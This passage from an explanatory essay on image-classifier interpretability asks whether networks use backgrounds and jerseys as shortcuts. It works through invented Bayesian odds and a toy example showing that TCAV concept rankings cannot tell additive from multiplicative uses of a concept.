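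A fall in accuracy on swapped backgrounds isn't even proof of a mistake, because a perfectly rational observer would also do worse. Suppose a round orange thing is either a basketball or an orange. On a court, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a basketball, and in a kitchen they are 99 to 1 against. The observer multiplies these odds by the evidence from the thing itself (all the numbers are invented):

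| Evidence from the object | Probability of a basketball on a court | Probability of a basketball in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, 5 to 1 for a basketball | 99.8% | 5% |
| Sharp, 10,000 to 1 for a basketball | 99.9999% | 99% |

An observer will call a blurred basketball in a kitchen an orange, and this is the best answer available. But the kitchen hardly matters if the ball's seams are clearly visible. We can therefore test for a shortcut by checking whether the context still changes the answer when the object is easy to see.

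Networks only partly pass this test. In the pasting experiment by Fatima and colleagues, an unrelated background mattered less for larger objects, as it should. But it still lowered the network's score by 17 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture, and a person can usually recognise an object of that size easily.

There is much less evidence about people. Xiao and colleagues write that people use backgrounds as context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted, and cite a 2003 paper by Antonio Torralba. They also think their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. That inference is reasonable, but they didn't show people the swapped backgrounds, and the human experiments on texture and shuffled pieces didn't test this either. Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognised almost all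 of their objects on a plain white background, so people can do without context when an object is clear. Their networks could too, but the researchers had chosen pictures that all four networks labelled correctly. A fair comparison would show people and networks the same objects on the same swapped backgrounds and record how much accuracy each loses.

It is fair to argue that ImageNet classifiers were never trained to pick out the object, since they learn from a single label for a whole photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues assume otherwise when they define an important concept. They give the object as an example of something necessary and the background colour as an example of something unnecessary, but the training doesn't enforce that difference. The argument doesn't apply to the chat models, because Hosseini and colleagues asked them whether a particular object was in the picture. The models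 sometimes answered "yes" because of a road or a bird feeder.

Jerseys are therefore a shortcut for "basketball" if the network fails to recognise the sport when the ball is clearly visible and nobody is wearing a jersey. If it still recognises the sport, the jerseys are useful extra evidence. The ranking can't distinguish these cases, because it comes from photographs that nearly all contain jerseys.

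### A name for a suspect

A concept ranking can identify a candidate shortcut. A background swap changes everything around an object at once, so it can reveal that a network depends on the surroundings but not which part matters. If jerseys rank high, the analyst has something specific to edit out of the pictures.

A ranking doesn't describe a chain of reasoning. Suppose j is the activation for jerseys and b the activation for the ball, and every basketball picture has j = 1 and b = 2. One network computes the logit 2j + b, and another computes j × b. The gradient is (2, 1) for both networks in every picture, so any CAV has the same sensitivity and the same TCAV score in both. Yet they respond quite differently when something is missing:

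| In the picture | Logit 2j + b | Logit j × b |
|---|---|---|
| Jersey and ball | 4 | 2 |
| Jersey only | 2 | 0 |
| Ball only | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the network with the logit 2j + b, either j or b can raise the logit by itself. The other network responds only when both are present. An analyst would see the same concept ranking for both networks.

The ranking also doesn't show how much computation the network needs to detect each concept. A network has to recognise jerseys in many colours, from many angles and on moving players before it can use them, and that may take most of its layers. It can do all this complicated processing and still draw a poor conclusion from the jersey. Concept circuits come closer to describing the steps involved, because they trace how concepts in one layer feed into concepts in the next.
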